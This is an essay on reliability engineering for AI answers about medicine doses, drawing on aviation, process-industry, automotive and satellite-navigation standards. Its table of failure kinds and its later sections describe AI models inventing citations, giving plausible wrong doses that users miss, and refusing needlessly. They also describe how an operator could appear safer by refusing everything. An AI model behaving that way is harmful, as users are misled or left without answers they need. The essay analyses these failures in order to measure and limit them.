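# Reliability engineering for AI-generated information in high-stakes settings: accuracy standards, error budgets and assurance

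## What counts as an error, and what reliability means

Reliability engineering is the study of how often a system fails, how much failure its users can tolerate, and what evidence would show that it stays within that limit. The discipline began with hardware, whose parts wear out or break at random. Software doesn't fail in these ways. Littlewood (1996), in *Evaluation of Software Dependability*, points out that software is pure design, so its failures all come from mistakes in somebody's thinking. Engineers have still found ways to quantify software failure, and aviation, the process industry, satellite navigation and laboratory medicine all set explicit limits on how often a system may be wrong. AI systems that answer the public's questions about medicine doses, legal deadlines and emergencies now raise the same problem, because a wrong answer can harm the person who relies on it.

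A hypothetical service answers one million typed questions a year from the public about medicine doses. Every figure given for it is assumed. The replies are written by a language model with access to reference texts, such as official product information. A language model is a program trained on a very large body of text. It builds an answer by repeatedly estimating which words could come next and picking among them. The picking usually involves chance, and small changes in wording shift the estimates, so the same question can get different answers.

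The wording of a prompt can greatly affect a model's accuracy. Zhao (2026), in *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models*, cites an experiment by Sclar and colleagues in which changing a prompt's format without changing its meaning moved LLaMA-2-13B's accuracy by up to 76 percentage points. That model is old and small by present standards, so an effect this large may not carry over to current systems. The experiment also didn't measure how often real users use the formats that lower accuracy.

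### The vocabulary of failure

A *demand* is one occasion when someone asks the service to do its job. For the dose service, a demand consists of one question and any exchange the model needs to answer it. If a father asks how much paracetamol to give his daughter, the model asks her weight, he replies and the model gives the dose, the whole exchange is one demand. The operator has to fix this boundary in advance and decide how to score abandoned conversations. Otherwise two assessors can get different failure rates for the same service because they counted demands differently.

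The *operational profile* is the list of the kinds of demand that users make, with how often each occurs. Suppose the model fails on 1 in 10,000 questions about adults and on 1 in 100 questions about children. If 5 per cent of the questions concern children, a million questions produce about 600 failures. If 30 per cent do, they produce about 3,100, and nobody has touched the software. In symbols, the probability of failure on a random demand is

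p = Σ P(d) × f(d),

where P(d) is the share of demands of kind d and f(d) is the probability that the service fails on a demand of that kind. Zhao gives the formula for a program that always returns the same output for the same input, so that f(d) is either 0 or 1. For a language model it can lie anywhere between, since the answer depends partly on chance and on how the user happens to phrase the question.

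Littlewood therefore calls it misleading to speak of "the" reliability of a program. For example, GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, scored 90.9 per cent on one set of reading-comprehension questions and 55.2 per cent on another. When Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Guo and colleagues (2025) changed only the assumed mix of the two sets, the reliability they inferred for the model changed substantially (*A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models*). They chose the mixes for illustration and did not measure them from users, and operators usually have no such measurements before launch either.

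A *failure* occurs when the service does not meet its requirements, so identifying failures depends on having requirements. The dose service, for example, might be required to state the dose that the current reference text gives for a person of the patient's age, weight and condition, include the warnings that apply, and refer the user to a pharmacist when the reference texts do not settle the question. Under these requirements, a referral is a failure if the reference texts do settle the question.

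*Severity* is how bad the consequences of a failure could be. A misspelt brand name and a tenfold overdose are both failures, but a single count that mixes them is of little use. The failures that matter most here are *dangerous errors*, which are wrong, incomplete or misleading answers that could cause serious harm if someone acted on them. An answer that recommends a tenfold overdose is a dangerous error even if the user checks the bottle and ignores the advice.

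The *grader* is the person, rule or model that decides whether an answer is a failure; software engineers call it a test oracle. The grader for the dose service might be a pharmacist, a rule that compares the number in the answer with the number in the reference text, or a second language model. A grader's verdict can be wrong. People disagree, and Zhao notes that model graders can favour longer answers, answers in a certain position, and answers like their own. When failures are rare, even a good grader can produce more false alarms than correct detections. Suppose 100 of the million answers are dangerous, and the grader catches all of them but wrongly flags 1 in 1,000 of the sound answers. It then reports about 1,100 dangerous errors, of which roughly 1,000 are false alarms.

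The failures of the dose service fall into five kinds.

| Kind of failure | Example | Severity |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong dose | A daily dose of methotrexate, where the reference text gives a weekly one | Serious, and in this case possibly fatal |
| Omitted warning | The usual ibuprofen dose, with no mention of the stomach ulcer that the user described | Often serious |
| Invented source | A correct dose, with a citation to a leaflet that does not exist | Low, unless it lends credit to a wrong dose |
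| Outdated rule | A maximum dose from an edition that the regulator has since revised | Depends on the size of the revision |
| Needless refusal | Advice to see a doctor, in reply to a question that the packet answers | Usually low, but high in an emergency |

These kinds of error overlap. An outdated maximum dose is also a wrong dose, but it has its own row because the remedy is different. The operator has to replace the outdated document, and improving the model will not help until that is done.

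### Accuracy, reliability and safety

*Accuracy* is the proportion of a fixed set of test questions that a system got right on one occasion. Those questions may not resemble what users ask, and the people who compile a test often have good reason to make them different. Zhao distinguishes debug testing from acceptance testing. Developers use debug testing to find and remove faults, so it deliberately favours hard or suspicious cases. Acceptance testing treats the system as if it were already in use and checks whether the evidence supports a claim about future failures. Most public benchmarks are closer to debug testing. A model that scores 90 per cent on hard pharmacology questions might fail on far fewer than one in ten of the public's questions, or on more if people write in half-sentences and leave out details such as a child's weight.

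*Reliability* is the probability that a service meets its stated requirements over a stated number of future demands under stated conditions. Littlewood explains that it has to be a probability because nobody knows which inputs will make the program fail or which inputs users will present next. A language model's output usually also involves chance. If demands fail independently, each with probability p, the chance of getting through N demands without a failure is (1 − p) to the power N. With p at one in a million and N at one million, that chance is only about 37 per cent. Independence is a strong assumption, because a mistake about a medicine in a reference text will reach everyone who asks about that medicine until somebody corrects it, which causes failures to cluster.

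At one failure in 100,000 questions, the operator of the dose service has ten failures a year, but a user who asks ten questions a year would wait 10,000 years on average for one. A user's experience that the system has "never been wrong" is therefore very weak evidence about the reliability of a service of this size.

*Safety* is freedom from unacceptable harm. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues stress that a system can be reliable but unsafe, or safe but unreliable. If the requirements for the dose service specify only the standard adult dose in the reference text, a service that almost always supplies that dose correctly is reliable. It is also unsafe, because the requirements wrongly apply that dose to people with failing kidneys, for whom it is too high. A service designed so conservatively that it sends four in ten users to a pharmacist with questions it should have answered is unreliable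 by any ordinary standard, but it harms hardly anyone as long as those users can reach a pharmacist.

The gap narrows if the operator counts only dangerous errors as failures. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues observe that the same statistical reasoning applies to safety and reliability when every failure is catastrophic. This definition suits the dose service because its error budget is the number of dangerous errors it may make in a year. But safety requires more than a low failure probability. According to Zhao, a safety claim also needs an analysis of the possible harms, who could suffer them and what might reduce them. An average over ordinary users also doesn't cover someone who sets out to extract a lethal dose from the service, because that person isn't a random draw from the operational profile.

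### From a wrong answer to an injury

Many of the systems for which engineers developed these ideas act on the world directly. The protection system of a nuclear reactor has to shut the reactor down when conditions become dangerous. If it fails to do so, the danger continues whether or not anybody believes a reading on a screen. An answer about a dose works through a person. Harm follows only if the answer is wrong, goes unnoticed, leads someone to act on it, and the action injures someone. ("Wrong" here includes incomplete and misleading.) The probability of injury on one demand is therefore a product:

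P(injury) = P(wrong) × P(unnoticed, if wrong) × P(acted on, if unnoticed) × P(injury, if acted on).

Each of the three extra factors can only lower the total, and for some errors the last factor is small. A healthy adult who takes one double dose of ibuprofen will seldom come to harm, though the factor is much larger for daily methotrexate. The second factor is less reassuring, because people ask about a dose when they do not know it, so they are badly placed to spot a wrong one. Zhao cites a 2024 study by Zhou and colleagues of three families of language models. The versions adapted to follow instructions were more often correct, but they also avoided fewer questions and gave more wrong answers that looked plausible. Human participants overlooked some of the errors, particularly on difficult questions. Those models are now several generations old, and the finding may not hold for current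 ones. But with any model, users have less reason to check a service the more often it is right.

The factors are also correlated. An invented citation makes a wrong dose more believable, so users are less likely to notice the error and more likely to follow it. An operator would underestimate injuries, perhaps by a lot, if it measured how often users catch obvious errors, such as an adult dose of 50 tablets, and applied that rate to believable ones. The estimate for each step has to come from errors of the same kind.

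A needless refusal also causes harm, because the user gets no answer and then guesses or waits. The product above leaves out this harm, so an operator who looked only at wrong answers could appear to improve safety by refusing everything.

### Why a count of faults is not a failure rate

A *fault* is a defect in the system, and a *failure* is what happens when a demand triggers that defect. Developers can count the faults they know about, but the count is a poor measure of reliability because some faults very rarely cause failures. The classic evidence is a 1984 study by E. N. Adams of nine large IBM software products. According to Zhao, about a third of the faults each surfaced, on average, once in roughly 5,000 years of use. Many customers run the same product, so such a fault can still come to light. A thousand installations running for five years accumulate 5,000 years of use.

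Zhao calculates that removing 100 faults that each surface once every 5,000 years lowers the failure rate by 100/5,000, or 0.02 failures a year. Removing a single fault that surfaces every five years lowers it by 0.2, ten times as much. A team could therefore fix a hundred defects and barely improve the reliability its customers experience.

Other accounts of industrial software show how unevenly failures are distributed across faults. Linger's *Cleanroom Software Engineering for Zero-Defect Software* cites Adams for failure rates that differ from fault to fault by some four orders of magnitude, and later work in which under 3 per cent of the faults caused nearly two-thirds of the reported failures. Boehm and Basili's *Software Defect Reduction Top 10 List* (2001) reports that about 0.3 per cent of the defects in nine large IBM products, presumably the same nine, accounted for about 90 per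 cent of the downtime. The last two figures need not agree, because one measures reported failures and the other measures downtime.

A high fault count in testing can even go with greater reliability in use. Fenton and Neil (1999), in *Software metrics*, describe a case study of two releases of a large commercial system with many hundreds of modules. Almost all the faults that testers found before release were in modules that showed almost no faults in operation. Fenton and Neil suggest that testers had worked harder on those modules and removed their faults, but they had no data on testing effort to check this, and they do not claim that the result holds for other systems.

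A language model has no defective lines of code to count, but its operator will soon have a list of questions it answers wrongly, and the length of that list can be just as misleading. Suppose reviewers of the dose service find 100 unusual drug combinations that the model always gets wrong, each of which comes up once in 100 million questions. Together they produce one failure a year. A single misreading of a common children's syrup, triggered by 1 question in 10,000, produces 100 failures a year. Tests that sample questions as often as they occur in real use will tend to find the syrup error first. Repairs are also risky because, as Littlewood notes, attempts to fix one fault commonly introduce another.

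The order of repair depends on severity as well as frequency, because one of the rare combinations might be fatal while the syrup error might only cause nausea. For software, Linger recommends separately testing rarely used functions whose failure would be grave, such as the code for the emergency shutdown of a nuclear reactor.

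## How tolerable risk becomes a permitted failure rate

Before engineers can set a limit on how often a system may fail, someone must decide how much risk people should have to tolerate. Data can inform that decision, but it is a political one. In Great Britain, much of this work falls to the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which regulates risks from work activities and advises ministers on the law.

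### Who decides what is tolerable

HSE's *Reducing risks, protecting people* (2001) gives three guideline figures for an individual's annual risk of death. The line between tolerable and unacceptable risk is 1 in 1,000 for workers and 1 in 10,000 for members of the public who are exposed to a risk for the benefit of society. HSE regards a risk below 1 in a million as broadly acceptable for either group. It argues that people already face a background risk of death of about 1 in 100 a year, averaged over a lifetime, so an additional risk of 1 in a million makes very little difference.

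HSE distinguishes "tolerable" risk from "acceptable" risk. A risk is tolerable if society as a whole will live with it for the sake of a benefit, provided that somebody is controlling it properly. Individuals may still object.

These limits came from agreements and political judgments rather than directly from accident statistics. HSE first proposed the figure for workers in its guidance on nuclear power stations, and it describes the upper limits as reflecting international agreements about the activities that are hardest to control. For major industrial sites, HSE treats an accident that kills 50 or more people as intolerable if its estimated frequency is above 1 in 5,000 a year. It took that level from a study of the installations at Canvey Island on the Thames. Parliament discussed the risks there, and ministers judged them to be just tolerable after improvements.

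HSE says the upper limits are rarely the deciding factor. In 1999/2000 the annual risk of death in construction was 1 in 21,438, about a twentieth of the limit for workers. An average can also hide the people most at risk. The public's annual risk of death from gas was about 1 in 1.5 million, below even the "broadly acceptable" line, but HSE still took enforcement action because some landlords skipped safety checks and put their tenants at much greater risk.

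The framework is old, but HSE still relies on it. In June 2025 HSE was reviewing its guidelines for inspectors but did not intend to change the principles. Tolerability of risk is also central to the decisions of ONR, the UK's nuclear regulator. Companies use the figures widely too, though HSE wrote them to explain its own decisions, not to instruct industry. *Risk tolerability targets; misconceived, misunderstood and misapplied*, by Stanley, Nicholls and colleagues, is critical of the results.

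### Staying under the limit is not enough

A risk between the two lines is tolerable only if the organisation that creates it has reduced it "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP). The test comes from a 1949 Court of Appeal judgment, *Edwards v National Coal Board*. The organisation weighs the risk against the money, time and trouble of averting it, and may leave the risk alone only if that sacrifice would be grossly disproportionate. HSE's *ALARP "at a glance"* gives two extreme examples. Spending £1 million would be grossly disproportionate to save five people from bruised knees, but not to prevent an explosion that could kill 150 people.

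ALARP is stricter than ordinary cost-benefit analysis, which justifies a measure only if its benefits exceed its costs. ALARP can require an organisation to take a measure even when the costs exceed the benefits. HSE gives no formula for how large the excess can be, except that a larger risk justifies a greater disproportion. Inspectors usually compare what an organisation does with recognised good practice instead of doing this calculation. If a technology is too new to have its own good practice, the organisation follows whatever practice does apply and then has to consider from first principles what more it could do. The hypothetical dose service would probably be in that position.

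Under this duty, a permitted failure rate is only an upper limit. The operator of the dose service would have to halve its dangerous errors if it could do so cheaply, even if its failure rate was already well below that limit.

### The rule that a new system must be at least as safe

A rival approach requires a new system to be at least as safe as the one it replaces, rather than setting an absolute limit on tolerable risk. French railways have long applied this rule under the name GAMAB (*globalement au moins aussi bon*, "on the whole at least as good"). The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 uses careful and competent human drivers as a benchmark for self-driving vehicles, which is a more demanding standard than the average driver. HSE applies the same idea on a small scale when it requires an organisation that wants to depart from good practice to show that its alternative controls the risk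 at least as effectively.

The comparative rule is attractive because nobody has to set an acceptable death rate, since people already live with the existing one. But the rule requires a measured failure rate for the old system, and often there isn't one. It also requires agreement on what to compare the new system with. Someone with a question about a dose might otherwise ask a pharmacist, read the leaflet in the packet, search the web or guess, and these are not equally safe.

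The comparative rule can also let the total harm grow. Suppose a telephone line staffed by pharmacists takes 20,000 calls a year and gives dangerous advice on 1 in 10,000, or two calls a year. An AI service that errs half as often satisfies the rule, but if it answers a million questions a year, it makes 50 dangerous errors. Whether that is an improvement depends on what the people asking the other 980,000 questions would have done without it. An average improvement may also conceal a worse service for some group, such as children, which a limit on each individual's risk is meant to prevent.

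### Where aviation's one in a billion comes from

Civil aviation's best-known limit started as a comparative rule and later became an absolute number. It allows each "catastrophic failure condition" an average probability on the order of 10^-9, or one in a billion, per flight hour. A failure condition is one or more failures considered together with their effect on the aircraft and the people in it. It is catastrophic if it would kill two or more people, usually with the loss of the aircraft.

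The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) explains the origin of the figure in its guidance to manufacturers. According to FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), the British aviation authority worked it out in the 1960s and 1970s for Concorde and the general British requirements that followed. The reasoning went like this:

1. Severe accidents happened about once in a million flight hours, a rate of 10^-6 per hour.
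2. About 10 per cent of them resulted from hazards in the design of aircraft systems, which gives 10^-7 per hour.
3. A new aircraft should do no worse, so all its catastrophic failure conditions together should stay below 10^-7 per hour.
4. An aircraft has no more than about 100 such conditions. Equal shares of 10^-7 give each of them 10^-9 per hour.

Only the first two steps rest on observation, and both are rough. The training company Sassofia (2024), describing the European version of the rule, attributes the accident rate to historical evidence. The FAA calls the 10 per cent a rough estimate. The third step is a policy choice, because past accident rates can't show that the past was safe enough. The FAA describes its aim in similar terms, as keeping the probability of a catastrophic accident from rising when designers added more safety-critical systems.

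The fourth step is a convention that the British authority adopted for convenience. Adding up the probabilities of every hazard had proved onerous and somewhat impractical, so the authority assumed there were 100 conditions and gave each the same allowance. Under this equal split, an aircraft whose only catastrophic condition had a probability of 5 × 10^-8 per hour would meet the overall target of 10^-7 but exceed the 10^-9 limit for that condition fiftyfold. The International Federation of Airworthiness attributes the figure of 100 to a typical large aircraft, but reports that the European regulator plans to apply 10^-9 to some electric air taxis as well. A small aircraft might have far fewer than 100 ways to fail catastrophically.

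If 1,000 aircraft of one type each fly 60,000 hours, the fleet accumulates 60 million hours. Over that time, a catastrophic failure condition that just meets the limit would be expected to occur 0.06 times. This fits FAA's definition of "extremely improbable" as not anticipated during the whole operating life of a type. With 100 such conditions at the limit, the expected number of catastrophes is six. FAA warns that its figures are not accident-rate goals. It has kept them because the safety achieved in service, through fail-safe design and engineering judgment as well as the figures, remains acceptable.

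Less severe failures have looser limits.

| Failure condition | Typical effect | Permitted average probability per flight hour |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slightly more work for the crew | On the order of 10^-3 or less |
| Major | Significantly more work for the crew, possible injuries | On the order of 10^-5 or less |
| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injury to a small number of people other than the flight crew | On the order of 10^-7 or less |
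| Catastrophic | Two or more deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | On the order of 10^-9 or less |

The words "on the order of" allow some leeway because component failure data are seldom precise. For a catastrophic condition, the FAA may accept a calculated value up to three times the limit. A design that meets the limit can still be unacceptable. With very narrow exceptions, no single failure may cause a catastrophe, and a calculated value below 10^-9 carries little weight if experience shows that the condition does occur.

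### Safety integrity levels

Chemical plants and refineries usually set a limit for one safeguard at a time. Many follow IEC 61508, the International Electrotechnical Commission's standard for safety functions that depend on electrical, electronic or programmable equipment. Such a function might close a valve when the pressure in a vessel rises too high. The standard defines four bands of required dependability, called *safety integrity levels* (SILs), and expresses them in two ways.

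| SIL | Low-demand mode: average probability of dangerous failure on demand | High-demand or continuous mode: dangerous failures per hour |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 10^-5 to below 10^-4 | 10^-9 to below 10^-8 |
| 3 | 10^-4 to below 10^-3 | 10^-8 to below 10^-7 |
| 2 | 10^-3 to below 10^-2 | 10^-7 to below 10^-6 |
| 1 | 10^-2 to below 10^-1 | 10^-6 to below 10^-5 |

Low-demand mode applies when the plant needs the function no more than once a year. A broken valve may then go unnoticed for months, so the useful measure is the probability that it is broken when the pressure rises. When demands are frequent, one will follow a breakdown almost immediately, so the rate of breakdowns is the better measure. The two columns differ by a factor of 10,000, roughly the number of hours in a year.

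Suppose that the pressure in a vessel rises dangerously 0.1 times a year, or once in ten years, and that an unprotected vessel would burst. The company decides that this hazard may add no more than 1 in 100,000 to an operator's annual risk of death, a hundredth of HSE's upper limit for workers. If a burst would kill the operator half the time, the tolerable frequency of bursts is 2 × 10^-5 a year. The safeguard may therefore fail with probability

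(2 × 10^-5) ÷ 0.1 = 2 × 10^-4,

or on 2 in 10,000 demands. That falls within SIL 3.

The SIL 3 band includes failure rates higher than the company's requirement allows. A safeguard that failed on 9 in 10,000 demands would qualify, but the vessel would burst four and a half times as often as the company had decided to tolerate. The calculation also assumes that whatever raises the pressure doesn't disable the safeguard. If a power cut did both, the company could not simply multiply the frequency of high pressure by the safeguard's failure rate.

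For hardware, engineers can calculate whether a design meets the target. If the valve sticks once in 2,500 years on average and the company tests it every year, a stuck valve goes unnoticed for half a year on average. The valve is therefore out of action for 0.5/2,500 of the time, or 2 in 10,000. Testing it twice a year would halve that.

The dose service doesn't fit this scheme well. Its operator might add a filter to block dangerous draft answers. If the model wrote 100 dangerous drafts a year, the filter would be in high-demand mode, for which the standard expresses the limit per hour. But the filter would catch some drafts and miss others, rather than break at some moment and stay broken until the next test, so a limit per dangerous draft is easier to interpret.

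### When a person can still catch the error

Carmakers have to consider whether a driver can recover from a fault. ISO 26262, the international safety standard for electrical and electronic systems in road vehicles, grades each hazardous event on three scales. Severity runs from S0 for no injuries to S3 for injuries that are probably fatal or that the victim may not survive. Exposure runs from E0 for almost inconceivable situations to E4 for those that occur in more than about a tenth of driving time. Controllability runs from C0 for events that drivers can generally control to C3 for those that are difficult or impossible to control.

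The combination of severity, exposure and controllability determines an *automotive safety integrity level* (ASIL) from A, the least demanding, to D. Some combinations need only ordinary quality management. When an event has the highest grades of severity and exposure, its classification depends only on controllability.

| Controllability | Share of drivers, or others involved, who could avoid harm | Level for S3 and E4 |
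|---|---|---|
| C1, simply controllable | 99 per cent or more | B |
| C2, normally controllable | 90 to 99 per cent | C |
| C3, difficult or impossible to control | Less than 90 per cent | D |

Controllability plays the same role as the probability that someone fails to notice a wrong answer and acts on it. If people reliably catch an error in time, the system can make that error more often without causing more injuries. But developers have to show that people do catch it. A manufacturer that wrongly rates a fault as C1 will develop the system less rigorously where drivers can't compensate for the fault.

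Aviation regulators are more reluctant to put numbers on human error. The FAA doesn't currently consider it feasible to quantify the probability of crew errors. A manufacturer may still take credit for the crew's response, but only after verifying that the system indicates the failure, that the crew will recognise it, and that they can reasonably be expected to complete the right action in time. If they can't, the manufacturer has to change the task or the system.

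When a wrong dose is believable, there is usually no indication of the error on the screen, so a parent is unlikely to notice it. A hospital pharmacist who reads the same answer beside the reference text is much more likely to notice. The same model could therefore need very different failure limits in the two settings, even if its answers were identical.

### Why software gets rigour instead of a rate

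The valve calculation works because valves of one design stick at different, unpredictable times, and engineers can count how often these *random hardware failures* happen. *Systematic failures* come from design faults, which are present in every copy of the product from the first day and cause a failure whenever the right conditions arise. Repeating the same software test every year will not find such a fault, and installing a second identical computer will not protect against it. Littlewood points out that software is all design, so all its failures are systematic.

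Systematic failures still have a rate, since nobody can predict when the triggering input will next arrive. Engineers usually have no way to find out that rate before the system enters service. Demonstrating a rate of 10^-9 failures per hour by direct testing would take far longer than any development programme could allow.

Regulators therefore ask for evidence about how the developers worked. Because exhaustive testing of a complex system may be impossible or impractical, the FAA accepts *development assurance*, which is planned work to find and correct errors in the requirements, design and implementation. The severity of a malfunction determines how rigorous this work must be, and assessors can judge that severity without understanding every line of code. The FAA gives the example of a system that predicts windshear, a sudden change of wind that can endanger an aircraft near the ground.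 Its software may be complicated, but only three kinds of failure matter: false alerts, misleading information and loss of the ability to predict.

Developers of airborne software usually follow DO-178C, a standard from the US body RTCA. It has five levels, from A for software whose failure could be catastrophic to E for software with no effect on safety. Level A has 71 objectives, compared with 26 at level D. At level A, for example, developers must trace the code back to the requirements and show that their tests exercise every decision in the program, including the independent effect of each condition within a decision. For many objectives, someone other than the developer must do the checking. IEC 61508 similarly has tables of techniques, which it recommends more strongly as the SIL rises. At SIL 4 it highly recommends formal methods, in which developers use mathematics to specify the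 software and prove properties of it.

Critics object that nobody has established a link between this rigour and a failure rate. Careless development probably produces worse software, but meeting 71 objectives doesn't show that software will fail less than once in a billion hours, or even once in a million. The problem is particularly awkward in IEC 61508, where "SIL 3" refers to both a numerical band and a set of recommended techniques, so readers can easily conclude that a team which used the techniques has met the numerical target.

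The standard-setters partly concede this point. DO-178C states that a software level doesn't imply a failure rate, and that safety assessors can't use levels as they use hardware failure rates. IEC likewise accepts that systematic integrity usually can't be quantified. They see rigour as a way to reduce faults where measurement isn't feasible, and consider a made-up probability worse than none. They can also cite the FAA's finding that the safety of aircraft in service is acceptable under rules that combine quantitative limits with fail-safe design and engineering judgment.

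That record is good evidence for the combination of software process, redundant systems and trained crews. It is much weaker evidence for the software process alone, because the redundant systems or the crews may have prevented a software fault from becoming an accident. The objection about the missing number is therefore still valid, though it doesn't show that the rigour is useless.

The record also comes from software that people wrote to detailed requirements, and some of the methods reveal little about a language model. Testers who exercise every decision in a conventional program learn something about how it behaves in each case. In a language model, much the same code runs for every question, and whether a dose is right depends mostly on billions of numerical weights set by training. A handful of questions could therefore exercise nearly all of the code without showing whether the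 model gives the right dose of methotrexate. Careful development would still help with the software around the model, such as the part that retrieves the reference text, but estimating a failure rate for the answers would require checking the answers themselves.

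## Accuracy standards for safety-critical information

Satellite positions, published runway coordinates and blood test results can injure someone only if a person or a machine acts on them, and the same is true of an AI answer about a dose. The fields that produce such data have had to decide how much error to allow, and their standards are the closest precedents for AI answers. But most of these data are single numbers, which are much easier to check than a paragraph of advice.

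### A position that comes with an error bound

A satellite navigation receiver calculates its position from its measured distances to several satellites. The US Global Positioning System (GPS) usually gives a good position but occasionally gives a misleading one, and its designers didn't build it for uses in which an error could kill. Aviation authorities therefore added monitoring systems on the ground. The US Wide Area Augmentation System (WAAS) has 38 reference stations at precisely surveyed points, where an error in the GPS signals shows up as a discrepancy. WAAS sends corrections to aircraft, along with figures for how large the remaining errors could be.

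The chapter *Satellite Based Augmentation Systems (SBAS)* gives four criteria for judging a navigation system. *Accuracy* is a statistical measure of how close the indicated position is to the true one. With WAAS, the horizontal error is typically below 0.75 metres 95 per cent of the time, and the vertical error below 1.2 metres. *Integrity* is the trust that users can place in the position. It requires an upper bound on the error at every moment, and a warning within a fixed time if the system can no longer guarantee that bound. *Continuity* is the probability that the service will last through an operation that has begun. *Availability* is the share of time that the service meets its requirements.

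Designers put integrity above accuracy, continuity and availability, but a system could achieve perfect integrity by never giving a position. The limits on continuity and availability rule that out. The FAA's *Phase II of the GNSS Evolutionary Architecture Study* (2010), a technical study that doesn't represent official policy, covers approaches that use satellite guidance down to 200 feet above the ground. It gives the international limit on the probability of losing service as 8 in a million for any 15 seconds, and takes 99.5 per cent availability at every airfield as the civil requirement.

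The receiver calculates a new error bound, called the *protection level*, with each position. Roturier, Chatre and Ventura-Traveset (2006), in *The SBAS Integrity Concept Standardised by ICAO*, explain the calculation. (ICAO is the International Civil Aviation Organization, the United Nations agency that sets aviation standards.) For height, the bound is

5.33 × √(Σ sᵢ² σᵢ²),

where σᵢ is the standard deviation of the error in the distance to satellite i, and sᵢ is the number of metres by which the calculated height moves for each metre of error in that distance. The factor 5.33 comes from the normal distribution, in which a value lies more than 5.33 standard deviations from the mean once in 10 million times.

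*Integrity Lessons from the WAAS Integrity Performance Panel* (Walter, Enge and DeCleene, 2012) gives an example with eight satellites. The combined standard deviation is about 6.2 metres, so the error bound is 33.3 metres, while a typical error is about a metre. The bound is this large partly because WAAS broadcasts standard deviations about three times as large as fault-free conditions require, to allow for faults.

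Whether a bound of 33.3 metres is good enough depends on what the aircraft is doing. The *alert limit* is the largest error that an operation can tolerate, and the *time to alert* is the longest that a dangerous error may last before the user gets a warning. Roturier and colleagues list these values:

| Operation | Horizontal alert limit | Vertical alert limit | Time to alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| En route, least demanding case | 4 nautical miles (7.4 km) | None | 5 minutes |
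| Approach without vertical guidance | 0.3 nautical miles (about 560 m) | None | 10 seconds |
| Approach with vertical guidance, type I | 40 m | 50 m | 10 seconds |
| Approach with vertical guidance, type II | 40 m | 20 m | 6 seconds |
| Category I precision approach | 40 m | 10 to 15 m | 6 seconds |

For approaches down to 200 feet, the FAA study uses a vertical limit of 35 metres and a time to alert of six seconds.

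Nobody on board knows the true error, so the receiver compares the bound with the alert limit. If the bound is larger, the receiver marks the service as unavailable for that operation, even though the position may be accurate. The danger is *hazardously misleading information*, which occurs when the true error exceeds the bound for longer than the time to alert without a warning. This counts as a failure even if the error is smaller than the alert limit.

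The probability of such a failure must stay below 2 × 10^-7, or 2 in 10 million, in any approach. ICAO writes the requirement as "1-2 × 10^-7", a subtraction that gives the probability that the information is sound, but it can be misread as a range from 1 to 2 in 10 million. The figure 1 in 10 million is also common because engineers often split the allowance equally between horizontal and vertical errors. The FAA study ranks misleading guidance on these approaches one severity level below catastrophic failures, whose probability must stay near 10^-9 per flight hour.

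### Wrong, but safe

Suppose an aircraft is descending towards a runway with a vertical alert limit of 35 metres, using the eight satellites in the example from Walter and colleagues. The bound is 33.3 metres, so the receiver allows the approach. Then a satellite low in the sky starts broadcasting a wrong orbit, which causes a 60-metre error in its distance. In this geometry, each metre of error in that distance moves the calculated height by a metre, so the height is now wrong by about 60 metres, far beyond the bound.

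The ground stations detect the discrepancy, and four seconds later the aircraft receives a message not to use that satellite. The receiver recalculates from the other seven. The new height is sound, but using one fewer satellite raises the bound to 48.6 metres, which is above the alert limit. The receiver therefore stops providing vertical guidance, and the crew break off the approach.

The height was dangerously wrong for four seconds, but the warning came within the permitted six, so the error did not count as hazardously misleading information. The crew lost one landing attempt, which counts against continuity. Without the warning, the same error would have been an integrity failure even if the aircraft had landed safely.

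This fault is invented, but real ones have been larger. *Satellite Based Augmentation Systems (SBAS)* lists five GPS faults since 2008, including a wrong orbit that caused errors of over 400 metres. When these faults occurred in view of WAAS, the system corrected the smaller errors and warned users of those too large to correct.

A monitor can be allowed to miss some faults if those faults are rare enough. Roturier and colleagues calculate the permitted probability of missing a fault by dividing the integrity requirement by the probability that the fault occurs. If a fault affected 1 approach in 10,000 and the requirement allowed it to go undetected on 1 approach in 10 million, the monitor could miss 1 such fault in 1,000. A chemical company uses the same calculation to set the target for a pressure safeguard.

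An answer from the hypothetical dose service would have no such bound. The nearest equivalent is the model's confidence score, which has no comparable guarantee.

### What the WAAS panel concluded

In late 1999 doubts arose about the original design of WAAS and about how its builders meant to prove it safe, so the FAA formed a panel of specialists from government, industry and universities. Over its first two years the panel changed several components because it couldn't be sure they met the integrity requirement. Walter and colleagues, who were members, describe what the panel learned.

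The panel applied the limit of 10^-7 to each approach, at the worst time and place covered by the claimed service. Extra protection for an aircraft hundreds of miles away can't make up for weaker protection at an airport. To define the probability of failure for a single approach, the panel imagined a very large number of users in the same place under the same conditions. The probability is the share of them whose error would exceed the bound.

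Engineers may still average over some conditions, such as the start of a storm in the ionosphere, an electrically charged layer of the upper atmosphere. These storms disturb satellite signals. They are certain to happen and the system can detect them, so the limit has to hold while one is under way. But the start of a storm is rare and unpredictable, so for the short time before the system detects it, engineers may factor in its low probability.

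This rule would be demanding for the dose service. The model fails more often on questions about children, and its average failure rate might look tolerable only because few people ask them. Users normally give the child's age, so the operator can see the higher risk in advance and couldn't offset it against the lower risk of other questions.

Walter and colleagues consider explicit *threat models* the most important lesson and what the original design most lacked. A threat model describes something that could push the true error beyond the bound, how large the error could be, and how likely it is. The panel's list included faulty satellite clocks, distorted signals, ionospheric storms, errors in the surveyed positions of ground antennas, and mistakes that WAAS itself could introduce. Each threat has a share of the total allowance, and engineers must show that the system keeps the threat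 within it.

No system can protect against every conceivable threat, so some have to be left off the list. Intuition is a poor guide to which threats to omit. A fault that happens once a century has about a 1 in 880,000 chance of happening in any given hour, which is well above 10^-7 per hour, even though once a century sounds negligible.

The panel also found that error measurements can be falsely reassuring. Most errors fit a normal (Gaussian) distribution well, but the rare large ones seldom do. One reason is that conditions change, so the data mix several distributions. In an illustration by Walter and colleagues, 2,900 errors come from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of one unit, and another 100 from one with a standard deviation of two. It is hard to tell from a graph that the errors have two sources. Yet an error of more than five units, which would occur about 6 times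 in 10 million under the narrower distribution alone, occurs about 4 times in 10,000 in the mixture.

The factor of 5.33 in the protection level assumes a normal distribution, so engineers have to inflate the standard deviations until that distribution covers the tails of the actual errors. ICAO's experts looked for a general way to do this but found none. According to Roturier and colleagues, they decided in 2000 to make each system's designer responsible for a method.

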